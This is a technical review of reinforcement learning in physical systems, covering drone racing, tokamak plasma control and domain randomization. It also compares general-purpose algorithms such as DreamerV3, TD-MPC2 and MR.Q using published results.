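RL controllers have beaten champion drone pilots and held fusion plasmas in shape, so the methods work on physical machines. In the best-documented cases, though, engineers first built a simulator of one machine, chose what the controller would measure and command, and wrote a reward with several parts. The RL algorithms were mostly standard.

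### A racing drone

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions around a 75-metre lap with seven gates. Swift used only its onboard sensors and computer. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second faster than the best human time.

The researchers trained the controller with PPO for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The controller is a small network that receives 31 numbers: the drone's position, velocity and orientation, the positions of the next gate's corners, and the previous action. It outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates. A separate convolutional network processes the camera images to find the gates, and conventional software combines these detections with motion estimates to work out where the drone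 is.

The reward at each step is

$$r_t = \lambda_1 (d_{t-1} - d_t) + \lambda_2 e^{\lambda_3 \delta^4} + r_t^{\text{cmd}} - r_t^{\text{crash}}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the next gate and $\delta$ is the angle between the camera's axis and the gate. The first term rewards progress. The second rewards keeping the gate in view, because the drone estimates its position better when it can see one. The third encourages smooth commands, and the last subtracts 5 for a crash. An agent rewarded only for finishing three laps would have earned almost nothing early in training.

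The simulator included the battery's changing voltage, the motor controller's quirks and a model of air resistance fitted to flights on the same track, but it still wasn't accurate enough. The team flew the real drone for about 50 seconds under a motion-capture system, measured how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, and added those differences to the simulator. They then trained the controller for another 20 million steps.

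Kaufmann and colleagues tested in simulation how much the corrections from flight data mattered. With simple physics and perfect position estimates, every method they tried completed the track. With realistic physics or realistic sensor errors, neither an RL controller trained without the corrections nor a conventional controller following a precomputed path could finish a lap. When they gave every method the same model of the sensor errors, all of them improved, but only Swift reliably completed the track. So RL needed the flight data to succeed under realistic conditions, and it used the data better than the conventional controller did.

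Swift is still a specialist. It can fail if the lighting changes, and its training didn't cover recovering from a crash. It also has no information about its opponent, so it takes the same risks even when it is far ahead.

### Controlling a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a hot plasma for fusion research. Conventional magnetic control combines several controllers, which engineers have to redesign for a new plasma shape. Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced these controllers with one network on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

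A plasma controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator ran on the real machine without further training. In the main test, its typical error was 0.62 kiloamps in the plasma's current and 0.75 cm in its shape, well within the goals of 5 kiloamps and 2 cm. Another controller kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for the full 200 milliseconds of the test. To train it, the team mainly had to change the simulated starting conditions and the reward.

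Degrave and colleagues used MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimization), an actor-critic algorithm that reuses stored experience. Their simulator was slow, so they needed an algorithm that learns from limited data, and they ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel for one to three days. The actor had to be small because it had to produce each command within 50 microseconds. The critic had no such limit because it was needed only during training. A critic with a memory and about 700,000 weights worked better than one with no memory and 3.4 million weights.

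Much of the remaining work was specific to TCV. The researchers measured the delays and noise in its sensors and power supplies and reproduced them in the simulator. If the simulated plasma entered conditions that the simulator represented poorly, they ended the run with a large penalty. TCV's power supplies can also get stuck when a coil's current changes direction, so for some experiments the researchers added a reward term that discouraged currents near zero. The controller learned to apply more voltage when it reversed a current.

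In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used SAC and a different simulator to train controllers for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They needed a new model of the devices that set the coil voltages. Operators sometimes rewire the coils to make a different plasma shape, and each trained controller works with only one wiring.

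In the first experiments on DIII-D, the plasma's outer edge drifted much closer to the wall than intended. The simulated plasmas had cooled during each training run, but the real plasma was being heated. For the next session, the team kept SAC but gave the simulated plasmas fixed temperature and density profiles based on measurements, scaled up or down at random in each run. The new controllers kept the shape within about 1.5 cm of its target. The more realistic physics is the most likely reason for the improvement, but the team also changed the reference plasmas and the number of sensors.

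### Tokamak controllers in 2026

Two controllers from autumn 2026 were designed for more complicated jobs but have run only in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained to start up a plasma in EAST, a Chinese tokamak. It has to raise the current and density, then lift the plasma off the inner wall and use magnetic fields to hold it away from the wall. It was trained with TQC, a relative of SAC that predicts a distribution of returns and discards the highest predictions.

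Their reward scores each goal from 0 to 1 and combines the scores with weights that favour the worst one:

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k, \qquad w_k \propto e^{-5 r_k}$$

If two goals score 0.9 and 0.1, their plain average is 0.5, but this reward is only about 0.11, so the controller can't make up for a badly wrong current with an excellent shape. It could, however, earn a decent reward by leaving the plasma against the wall, so the researchers added a bonus of 1 for every step after the plasma leaves the wall. In 1,024 simulated start-ups, the controller lifted the plasma off the wall in 86% and still had it off the wall at the end in 58%. Most failures came at high target currents.

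In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) used PPO to control a simulated plasma on the scale of ITER, the large international tokamak. The controller adjusts the plasma's current, heating and height-to-width ratio to reach targets for its stored energy and safety factor, a measure related to its stability. The reward is the product of the scores for the two targets, so it is high only when the plasma is close to both. Without retraining, the controller responded sensibly to a false energy reading and kept control when the researchers changed the simulator's physics. They report only one training run.

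Researchers have used MPO, SAC, TQC and PPO to control tokamaks, and PPO was also used to train Swift. Nobody has compared the four on the same tokamak, so one may be much better than the others. But all four existed before these projects, which suggests that a team with a good simulator and reward can often use a standard algorithm.

### Companies, balloons and legged robots

Castro lists ten examples of deployed RL, including inventory management at Amazon, gas turbines at Siemens and matching drivers with riders at Lyft. He says most, and perhaps all, required a team of RL experts. The Lyft system needed "extensive engineering work, practical RL expertise, realistic simulators, and parameter tuning". Castro and colleagues reported an RL controller for stratospheric balloons in 2020, but he now lists it as no longer active.

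Legged robots have also learned to walk in simulation before walking on real ground, in some cases after only minutes of training. PPO is the usual algorithm for robots because it can learn from thousands of simulated copies of a robot at once. Recent work on humanoid walking suggests that SAC can be adapted to learn this way too.

### Why not train on the machine itself?

Training on a real machine takes too long. In one robot-arm task from 2018, 150,000 steps took about three hours, including resets. At that pace, Swift's 100 million steps would have taken about 2,000 hours, and an untrained drone would have crashed often in that time. Degrave and colleagues add that collecting useful data from a tokamak already requires a good controller, especially for plasma shapes that nobody has produced before.

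Delays also cause problems, because RL algorithms usually assume that the agent acts on the current state. A drone flying at 100 km/h travels more than a metre in the 40 milliseconds that Swift takes to react. Real machines also change as batteries run down, motors heat up and operators rewire coils. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of applications that involve people and little data, warns that a large enough change may force engineers to redesign the algorithm and deploy it again. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) attribute such difficulties to assumptions in RL research that rarely hold in practice. They built simulated tasks that reproduce the difficulties so that researchers could study them one at a time.

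Ng worried that RL researchers couldn't share physical robots the way others share datasets. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots* (2018), Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues had already tried to get round this by using robots that anyone could buy. They set six tasks for an industrial arm, a single motor and a robot based on a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Four algorithms learned directly on the hardware, in more than 450 runs and 950 hours.

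For each algorithm, the researchers tried 30 random combinations of seven hyperparameters on two of the tasks. Results ranged from good performance to no learning at all, and the settings could matter much more than the choice of algorithm. The best settings differed between the tasks, but settings that did well on one tended to do well on the other. The researchers then used the best settings from one arm task on the four remaining tasks. TRPO, PPO and soft Q-learning (a forerunner of SAC) learned on every task they were tested on, although the researchers tested only TRPO on the hardest task, docking the vacuum robot at its charger. DDPG did badly on the arm and the motor.

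Simple hand-written controllers still beat RL overall, by a large margin on some tasks. RL was more competitive at docking, which is harder to script. The hardware also caused problems. Soft Q-learning explored so aggressively that the motor often overheated and overnight runs failed. Someone also had to keep untangling the vacuum robots' cables.

These algorithms are now old, and faster simulators have changed how people train robots. The study is still useful because it shows that standard algorithms could learn on real hardware without a simulator, as long as the tasks were short and the researchers set them up carefully.

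### Domain randomization, step by step

A controller trained in one simulator may exploit details that are wrong, such as a floor with slightly too much grip. Domain randomization trains it in many slightly different simulators instead:

1. Engineers list the properties that the simulator may get wrong, such as mass, friction and motor strength.
2. They choose a range for each one, ideally from measurements of the real machine.
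3. At the start of each simulated episode, the software draws a random value from each range. If a leg normally weighs 2 kg and the software draws a factor of 1.15, it weighs 2.3 kg for that episode.
4. The controller usually doesn't receive these values, so it has to cope with whatever its sensors report.
5. The algorithm updates the controller using episodes with many different values.
6. Engineers then run the finished controller on the real machine, often without further training.

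If $\theta$ stands for all the random properties and $p$ for the distribution they come from, training looks for the policy with the best average result:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

Suppose a fast gait scores 10 on a normal floor and 0 on a slippery one, while a careful gait scores 7 on both. Training only on the normal floor favours the fast gait. Training equally on both floors favours the careful gait, which averages 7 while the fast one averages 5. The robot gives up some speed on the normal floor in return for not falling on the slippery one.

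The ranges must therefore be wide enough to include the real machine but not so wide that the controller becomes too cautious or can't learn the task. Degrave and colleagues took theirs from past experiments on TCV. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't randomize Swift's physics and relied instead on their 50 seconds of flight data. In their tests, a controller trained with randomization but without that data couldn't complete a lap under realistic conditions.

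### Does randomization favour one algorithm?

PPO may be popular in robotics because other algorithms cope badly with randomized training. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested this by training PPO, SAC and the model-based algorithm TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks, with no randomization and with four levels of it. The table shows how far each randomized property could differ from its normal value.

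| Property | Narrow | Moderate | Broad | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | ±15% | ±20% | ±30% | −50% to +80% |
| Joint damping | −30% to +50% | −40% to +70% | −50% to +100% | −70% to +200% |
| Motor strength | ±15% | ±20% | ±30% | −50% to +60% |
| Friction | ±30% | ±40% | ±50% | −70% to +100% |
| Limb length | ±5% | ±10% | ±15% | ±20% |

They then tested the controllers on 15 versions of each task with nearly normal physics and 15 with larger changes, such as masses 15% to 30% above or below normal. Randomization could help all three algorithms, and none had a consistent advantage. Wider ranges weren't reliably better, even when only they covered the test conditions. On a task where a finger spins an object, narrow randomization worked well for all three algorithms, including on physics outside its range.

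PPO often reached a good score in less time than SAC and TD-MPC2, even though it generally needed more simulated steps, because it learned from 2,048 simulations at once. SAC and TD-MPC2 were run in their standard setup, with one simulation each, so a parallel version of SAC might close the gap.

Hamed and colleagues also chose the best of several training runs for the transfer tests and ran every test in the same simulator. Real robots have faults that five properties can't cover. Even so, the time comparison shows why benchmark results can mislead someone choosing an algorithm. Most RL papers report how much an algorithm learns per step, which matters when each step adds wear to a robot. A team with a fast simulator may care only about how soon it gets a working controller, and ranking algorithms by that time can reverse their order.

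### Is defining the problem the hard part?

Mannor argues that for most problems of interest, defining the problem takes more effort and ingenuity than finding the best algorithm. He approaches RL as an engineer would, and lists five things that a system needs in the real world. The drone and tokamak controllers meet only some of them:

- *Accountability* means that the system can explain its actions. None of these controllers can. On TCV, the researchers worked out the plasma's shape only after each experiment.
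- *Adaptivity* means working in varied conditions. The TCV and DIII-D controllers coped with changes in heating, but Swift may fail in different light.
- *Awareness* means recognizing poor performance and taking account of others. Swift raced without knowing where its opponent was.
- *Life-cycle consciousness* means that engineers can test, debug and replace parts of the system. The TCV team automatically checked every controller's timing before using it, but on DIII-D a change of wiring calls for a new controller.
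- *Scalability* means improving with more data and computing power. Training on TCV's simulator used 5,000 copies, though far fewer gave similar results in moderately more time.

Mannor says a system that doesn't meet these requirements is unlikely to work in a real application. Swift and the tokamak controllers did work, but in short trials supervised by the people who built them. A product that has to run for years without its inventors would need to meet those requirements much more fully.

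The cases more strongly support his claim about where the effort goes. The Swift and DIII-D teams kept the same kind of algorithm and got much better results by making their simulators more accurate. Mannor and Tamar (2023), in *Towards Deployable RL*, add that standard benchmarks hide this work because they supply the states, actions and rewards ready-made. They want researchers to work on real problems that are worth solving whichever method succeeds. *Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2023), a survey of the difficulties developers face, found that problems with the environment were the most popular topic. That fits Mannor's view, although the most popular topic may not be the one that takes the most work.

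Others argue that better algorithms would remove much of this effort. RL has already removed some of it on TCV, where a new plasma shape no longer requires a new set of conventional controllers. Mannor and Tamar describe a more ambitious approach, in which researchers train one agent on many problems and then use it as a component in real systems. In 2023 they thought this was still at an early stage.

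Some of what looks like part of the problem definition compensates for weak algorithms. Swift's goal was to finish three laps first, and the rewards for approaching a gate and keeping it in view were added to help PPO learn. The EAST controller included a bonus because the algorithm might otherwise never have tried lifting the plasma off the wall. An algorithm that explored better might need neither those rewards nor the bonus. One that learned from much less data could do more of its training on the real machine, with a less accurate simulator.

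However good the algorithm was, people would still have to decide which plasma shape is worth producing, how close a coil may come to its current limit, and how much risk of a crash to accept for a faster lap.

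## How general are the algorithms built to run without retuning?

A few RL algorithms can learn dozens of different tasks with the same settings, which is the closest anyone has come to the "ResNet" that Mannor asked for. The best known are DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. Each beat many specialized algorithms in its inventors' tests. But none leads on every benchmark, and people still have to make more choices than "fixed settings" suggests.

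### How DreamerV3 learns

Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that DreamerV3, a model-based algorithm, outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks. Its world model, critic and actor all learn at the same time while the agent plays, and the actor learns entirely from experience simulated by the world model.

The world model turns each observation $x_t$ into a compact code $z_t$ and carries a memory $h_t$ from step to step:

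$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

The memory at each step combines the previous step's memory, code and action. An encoder $q$ produces the code from the memory and the new observation, while a second network $p$ predicts the same code from the memory alone. Other networks use the memory and the code to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the observation. Reconstructing the observation forces the code to contain useful information.

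Training also pushes the guessed code and the real one towards each other. If this pressure is too strong, the encoder can make its codes easy to guess by leaving everything out. Earlier world models needed more pressure for detailed 3D scenes, to discard irrelevant detail, and less for simple games, where a few pixels might be the ball. DreamerV3 puts only a small weight on simplifying the codes and switches the pressure off whenever the mismatch between the two codes falls below a fixed threshold. Hafner and colleagues found that this worked for both kinds of picture.

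Once the predictor can predict codes well, the model can continue a sequence without new observations. It starts from a stored moment. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next code and reward, and this repeats for about 15 steps. The critic learns to estimate returns from these imagined sequences, using its own estimates for rewards beyond the last step, so DreamerV3 still bootstraps. The actor makes an action more probable if it led to a better result than the critic estimated. In the real environment, the actor chooses an action without the search that MuZero performs before each move.

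### Rewards of 1 and 1,000

Much of DreamerV3's design deals with differences in scale. Suppose one game gives a reward of 1 and another gives 1,000, and an untrained network predicts 0 for both. With an ordinary squared error, the second game's gradient is 1,000 times as large, so a learning rate that suits one game will be far too large or too small for the other.

The symlog function compresses large numbers and, unlike an ordinary logarithm, also works for zero and negative ones:

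$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

DreamerV3 applies a function called symlog to numerical observations, such as a robot's joint speeds. Symlog shrinks large numbers but hardly changes those close to zero. It turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.91, so the second number ends up only ten times the first. DreamerV3 reverses the function when it needs a prediction in the original units.

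DreamerV3 uses two-hot targets for rewards and values. Like the targets for V-Simba's critic, they split each number between two neighbouring categories, but DreamerV3's 255 categories are unevenly spaced. They are close together near zero and far apart at the extremes, reaching about 485 million in either direction. A target of 1 becomes a 62% probability of 0.88 and a 38% probability of 1.20. A target of 1,000 becomes a 14% probability of 872 and an 86% probability of 1,021. As in V-Simba, the gradients stay small however large the target is.

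The actor needs a separate remedy because it weighs returns against an entropy bonus. DreamerV3 measures the gap $S$ between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, smooths it over time, and divides each advantage by

$$\max(1, S)$$

Suppose returns mostly lie between 0 and 1 in one game and between 0 and 1,000 in another. An action that does 0.2 better than expected in the first game corresponds to one that does 200 better in the second. Dividing each advantage by the range of returns in its game gives 0.2 in both cases, so the same entropy weight of 0.0003 works for both. Using percentiles to measure the range keeps a few extreme returns from determining the scale.

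The lower limit of 1 keeps the agent exploring when rewards are rare. Without it, if returns varied by only 0.01, dividing by $S$ would magnify random errors a hundredfold, and these could outweigh the entropy bonus. But the limit also means that DreamerV3 corrects only for large rewards, so dividing all the rewards in the first game by 1,000 could still change how the agent behaves.

### Results in eight domains

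A 2024 revision of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, gives the following scores. The last column shows a strong specialized algorithm from each comparison. The GPU time is for one run on a single A100.

| Domain | Tasks | Steps per task | GPU-days | DreamerV3 | PPO | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari (median, human = 100) | 57 | 200 million | 7.7 | 830 | 180 | MuZero: 693 |
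| ProcGen games with random levels | 16 | 50 million | 16.1 | 66.0 | 42.8 | PPG: 64.9 |
| DMLab 3D mazes and puzzles (human = 100) | 30 | 100 million | 2.9 | 71.4 | 35.9 | IMPALA: 66.3 |
| Atari 100k (mean, human = 100) | 26 | 400,000 | 0.1 | 125 | 11 | IRIS: 105 |
| BSuite diagnostic tests | 23 | varies | 0.5 | 66 | 49 | Boot DQN: 60 |
| Simulated robots, numerical input | 18 | 500,000 | 0.3 | 754 | 215 | D4PG: 733 |
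| Simulated robots, images | 20 | 1 million | 0.1 | 786 | 206 | DrQ-v2: 705 |
| Minecraft (12 milestones) | 1 | 100 million | 8.9 | 9.1 | 5.1 | IMPALA: 7.1 |

DreamerV3 beat PPO by a wide margin in every domain, although PPO also used a single group of settings that the researchers had tuned for all the domains. Its lead over specialized algorithms varies more. On DMLab, it outscored IMPALA, which had ten times as much data. On ProcGen, it barely beat PPG and lost to ordinary PPO in four of the 16 games, with only one run per game. EfficientZero scored 190 on Atari 100k, but under different rules. The *Nature* version extends the robot tests with numerical inputs to 20 tasks and a million steps. It reports that DreamerV3 matches TD-MPC2 on those tests and beats it when the inputs are images.

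These comparisons measure training in environment steps rather than hours. Hafner and colleagues say their PPO ran about ten times as fast as DreamerV3 in its least demanding configuration, unless the environment was the bottleneck.

DreamerV3's most impressive result is in Minecraft, because the researchers didn't tune it for the game. The agent has to collect a diamond after first obtaining 11 other items, such as wood, a furnace and an iron pickaxe. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it gets each of the 12 items in an episode, which can last 36,000 steps. All ten training runs found at least one diamond without human examples or a series of easier lessons. None of the PPO, IMPALA or Rainbow agents did, even though the researchers had tuned all three. However, by the end of training, DreamerV3 still collected a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

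The researchers also made the game easier to learn by reducing the controls to 25 actions, including ready-made crafting commands, and making blocks break faster. In the normal game, a player has to hold a button for hundreds of steps to break a block, and an agent choosing at random would do that about once in $10^{560}$ attempts. VPT, an earlier agent that learned from recordings of human players, found diamonds with more realistic controls, but it trained on 720 GPUs for nine days, while DreamerV3 used one GPU for the same length of time.

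### TD-MPC2 plans before each action

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) also learns a world model, but trains it to predict rewards, values and its own next internal state rather than to reconstruct observations. To choose an action, the algorithm samples many short sequences of actions and scores each one by adding up the predicted rewards and the estimated value of the final state. It then samples new sequences close to the best ones, repeats this several times, and carries out only the first action before planning again.

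Using the same settings for every task, TD-MPC2 outperformed SAC, DreamerV3 and its predecessor, TD-MPC, across 104 continuous-control tasks from four benchmarks, even though SAC and TD-MPC had settings chosen for each task. The researchers hadn't run TD-MPC2 on one of the benchmarks, MyoSuite, which simulates muscles and bones, before the reported experiments. The MyoSuite results are therefore better evidence that the algorithm transfers to new tasks than results on a benchmark used during development.

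TD-MPC2 can't play Atari, because its method of sampling actions needs a continuous range. Hansen and colleagues left discrete actions as an open problem and concluded that nobody had yet found an algorithm that "truly masters *everything* out-of-the-box".

### How MR.Q works

With MR.Q (model-based representations for Q-learning), Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether an agent can get the benefits of a world model without planning or simulating experience. They suspected that a world model helps mainly because learning to predict gives the network good internal features. There is some support for this from DreamerV3, where Hafner and colleagues removed the training signals one at a time and found that performance depended more on reconstructing observations than on predicting reward and value.

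The argument for MR.Q starts with a simple case. Suppose the value of each state and action is a weighted sum of features, $Q(s,a) = z_{sa}^\top w$. A model-based learner finds weights $w_r$ that predict the reward from the features, and a matrix $W_p$ that predicts the next features. Applying the matrix repeatedly gives all future rewards, so the value weights are

$$w = w_r + \gamma W_p w_r + \gamma^2 W_p^2 w_r + \dots$$

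A model-free learner doesn't build $W_p$, but its bootstrapped updates settle where $w = w_r + \gamma W_p w$. Repeatedly substituting this equation into itself gives the same sum. With a single feature, $w_r = 1$, $W_p = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, both learners arrive at $1/(1 - 0.891)$, or about 9.2.

Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that the error in the values is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest combined error in predicting rewards and next features. Features that predict both well will therefore give accurate values. The guarantee is loose, since the factor is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The practical algorithm also departs from the theory in several ways, such as using a nonlinear value network because the learned features are never perfect.

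The practical algorithm works like this:

1. One network turns the observation into a list of 512 numbers, the state embedding. It has convolutional layers for images and ordinary layers for numerical input.
2. A second network combines the state embedding with an action to give another 512 numbers, the state-action embedding.
3. A single linear layer uses the state-action embedding to predict the reward, the next state embedding and whether the episode ends. Training chains these predictions over five recorded actions. The reward targets are two-hot, with DreamerV3's uneven spacing.
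4. A version of TD3 learns a policy from the state embedding and two critics from the state-action embedding, without changing either embedding. It uses three-step targets and divides them by the average size of recent rewards.

MR.Q's embeddings hide the differences between images and joint angles, or between joystick moves and forces, so everything after them can stay the same. Unlike DDPG, MR.Q can follow the critic's gradient on Atari, because it uses a smooth approximation to choosing one action from a list.

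### Where MR.Q wins and loses

Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q on 118 environments from four benchmarks, with ten seeds and the same settings throughout. The table shows average scores. Gym and DeepMind here refer to the two collections of MuJoCo robots that include the two Hoppers. The other algorithms used the default settings from their inventors or software library.

| Benchmark | Environments | MR.Q | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | PPO | Another strong algorithm |
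|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym robots (TD3 = 1) | 5 | 1.46 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.45 | TD7: 1.57 |
| DeepMind robots, numerical input (maximum 1,000) | 28 | 835 | 530 | 783 | 254 | TD7: 566 |
| DeepMind robots, images (maximum 1,000) | 28 | 602 | 463 | 492 | 110 | DrQ-v2: 510 |
| Atari (human = 1) | 57 | 2.54 | 3.74 | not tested | −0.09 | Rainbow: 1.08 |

MR.Q came first on both DeepMind benchmarks and second on the other two. It was also much smaller and faster than DreamerV3, whose Atari network has 40 times as many weights. The other algorithms' results show that success on one benchmark carries over little to others. TD7, a successor to TD3, was best on the Gym robots but far behind TD-MPC2 on the DeepMind ones. On Gym, TD-MPC2 did only about as well as the much older TD3.

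Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. MR.Q's lead over TD-MPC2 with numerical input comes entirely from four tasks with a simulated dog, where MR.Q averaged 832 and TD-MPC2 averaged 416. On the other 24 tasks, TD-MPC2 was slightly ahead, at 844 to 836. On Atari, a few very high scores inflate the averages, and the medians of DreamerV3 and MR.Q are closer, at 1.25 and 0.96. PPO scored below random play mostly because it ran with its default settings for only 10 million frames. With 200 million frames and better settings, it scored well above the human level in DreamerV3's tests.

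Fujimoto and colleagues also changed MR.Q's design one part at a time, with five seeds. The table gives the average change in score, with the DeepMind scores divided by 1,000.

| Change to MR.Q | Gym | DeepMind, numerical | DeepMind, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error for rewards instead of two-hot targets | +0.10 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.79 |
| Predictions chained over one step instead of five | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33 |
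| One-step value targets instead of three-step | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.70 |
| Features learned only from values | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |
| Linear value function | −1.17 | −0.58 | −0.41 | −1.35 |

Learning features by prediction helped on all four benchmarks, which is good evidence for the main idea. But a researcher who tested only on Gym would probably have chosen a squared error and one-step predictions, and the resulting algorithm would have been much worse at Atari. The gains on Gym from these choices are small, and the one from squared error could be due to chance.

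The effects also differ between tasks in the same benchmark. Replacing three-step value targets with one-step targets lowered the score on Gym's Humanoid from 10,223 to 2,328 but raised the score on Ant from 6,901 to 7,757. Three-step targets are a compromise between tasks that would each do better with a different number of steps.

### Why do the papers disagree about DreamerV3?

Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3 matched or beat the best specialists on simulated robots, while Fujimoto and colleagues found it well behind, partly because the two groups tested it on different tasks. Hafner and colleagues included no dogs or humanoids in their robot tests, but Fujimoto and colleagues included seven such tasks with numerical input. DreamerV3 averaged about 8 points out of 1,000 on those seven, against 723 for MR.Q. Without them, DreamerV3's average rises from 530 to 704 and MR.Q's from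 835 to 873, which shrinks the gap from 305 points to about 170. Hafner and colleagues' eight domains also left out the Gym robots, where DreamerV3 did worse than TD3.

DreamerV3's failure on the dog tasks is well established, because Hansen and colleagues had already found it numerically unstable there. They used the 2023 version, so Hafner and colleagues' later revision of the algorithm apparently didn't fix the problem.

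The rest of the gap is harder to explain. Both teams tested DreamerV3 on the same 20 image-based robot tasks, each for a million frames. It averaged 786 in the runs by Hafner and colleagues, but only 639 in those by Fujimoto and colleagues. MR.Q averaged 817 on these tasks, so it leads by either 31 or 178 points, depending on which DreamerV3 runs it is compared with. On Reacher Hard, where an arm has to touch a small target, DreamerV3 scored 862 in one set of runs and 338 in the other.

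Fujimoto and colleagues, an experienced team, got much lower scores from DreamerV3 than its inventors did. They ran the public code with its recommended settings for these robots and changed it slightly to match their way of measuring scores. The amount of data can't explain the gap, and both teams used several seeds. A difference in code version, network size or number of updates might be responsible. The gap matters because DreamerV3 is meant to work without retuning.

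The two papers agree on Atari only because Fujimoto and colleagues copied DreamerV3's scores from its inventors instead of rerunning it. They compared the algorithms after 10 million frames, a twentieth of the way through DreamerV3's training. DreamerV3 led at that point, even though its inventors had chosen the number of updates per frame to suit the full 200 million frames. More updates per frame might have made its early lead even larger.

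### DreamerV3's techniques inside PPO

Symlog, two-hot targets and return normalization don't depend on a world model, so they might make other algorithms more general too. In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) added them to PPO, along with two smaller techniques. They tested the result on 57 Atari games and 35 DeepMind robot tasks, using about 12,000 GPU-hours.

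Atari was a demanding test of how well the techniques handle different reward scales, since the highest possible scores range from 10 in *Surround* to 89 million in *Video Pinball*. When PPO received the raw rewards, the techniques improved it enormously, and most of the improvement came from symlog. But PPO still only did about as well as it does with reward clipping, which takes one line of code. When the researchers left clipping on, the techniques made little difference. On the robot tasks, where the total reward for each episode already lies between 0 and 1,000, they made PPO worse.

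Two-hot targets hurt PPO in nearly every combination. The range of categories greatly affected performance, and PPO with two-hot targets did worse than ordinary PPO on Atari even when symlog handled the range. Sullivan and colleagues also had to slow the moving average used for percentile scaling, by different amounts on the two benchmarks. Adkins and colleagues later found a similar problem with percentile scaling, which raised PPO's tuned scores but made it more sensitive to its settings.

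The techniques do help in DreamerV3. Hafner and colleagues removed them one at a time on 14 tasks and found that each helped on average, although each was critical on only some of the tasks. PPO may need them less because its standard code already normalizes advantages. Two-hot targets also helped MR.Q a great deal on Atari, where it used them to predict rewards instead of values. A technique that is essential in one algorithm can therefore harm another, so researchers can't build a general-purpose algorithm just by collecting techniques that worked elsewhere.

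### What "fixed settings" leave out

Some of DreamerV3's settings vary between domains. Hafner and colleagues adjusted its replay ratio, which is the number of stored steps it trains on for each new step it takes. In the preprint, the ratio is 32 for Minecraft, DMLab and the long Atari runs, 512 for the robots and 1,024 for BSuite. The network has 200 million weights for most domains and 12 million for the robots. A newcomer still has to make these choices, but they are easier than tuning a learning rate. More updates and larger networks reliably improved DreamerV3 in its inventors' tests, so the choices depend mostly on how much computing power is available.

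MR.Q keeps its replay ratio and learning rates fixed, but people still choose its inputs and how often it acts. It repeats each action for four frames on Atari and two on the DeepMind robots, and doesn't repeat actions on Gym. It receives the last four images on Atari and the last three from the robots. These choices are standard for well-known benchmarks, but someone has to make them for each new problem. Castro's experiments showed that they can have a large effect on DQN.

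DreamerV3 fixes the discount factor at 0.997 and MR.Q fixes it at 0.99, so a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 5% of its value in DreamerV3 but only 0.004% in MR.Q. Someone whose task has long delays before rewards would probably have to change MR.Q's discount factor, and the theory does not guarantee that the other settings would still work.

Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that MR.Q isn't equipped for hard exploration or for problems where the agent can't see the full state. It explores by adding noise to its actions, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* it scored 50, against 1,310 for DreamerV3 and 4,753 for a human player. DreamerV3's memory helps when information is hidden, and it scored 0.62 out of 1 on BSuite's memory tests, where DQN scored 0.02. But DreamerV3 has no dedicated exploration method either, and it scored 0.01 on BSuite's exploration tests. Boot DQN, which trains several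 value networks and uses a different one to choose actions in each episode, scored 0.68 on the same tests.

All three algorithms have also been used for a much narrower range of tasks than PPO. Fujimoto and colleagues note that PPO has succeeded in team video games, drone racing and language models, and say that no single study could test a new algorithm so widely. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based methods for continuous control, but says its robustness and its reliability in deployment remain open problems.

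In the few comparisons by other teams from 2026, V-Simba performed about as well as MR.Q on the hardest robot tasks, and Hamed and colleagues found no consistent advantage for TD-MPC2. MR.Q and TD-MPC2 are still worth trying with their default settings on a new robot with a slow simulator, but PPO may be a better choice for someone who can run thousands of simulations at once.

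## Can a general learning rule be discovered automatically?

People chose what each network in DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q should predict and which targets it should learn from. A computer can also search for these choices by testing a learning rule in many environments and changing it so that agents learn better. The best-known result, DiscoRL, beats hand-designed algorithms on Atari and works on several games that were not used to discover it. In later tests on other kinds of task, it sometimes performed worse than algorithms as old as DQN.

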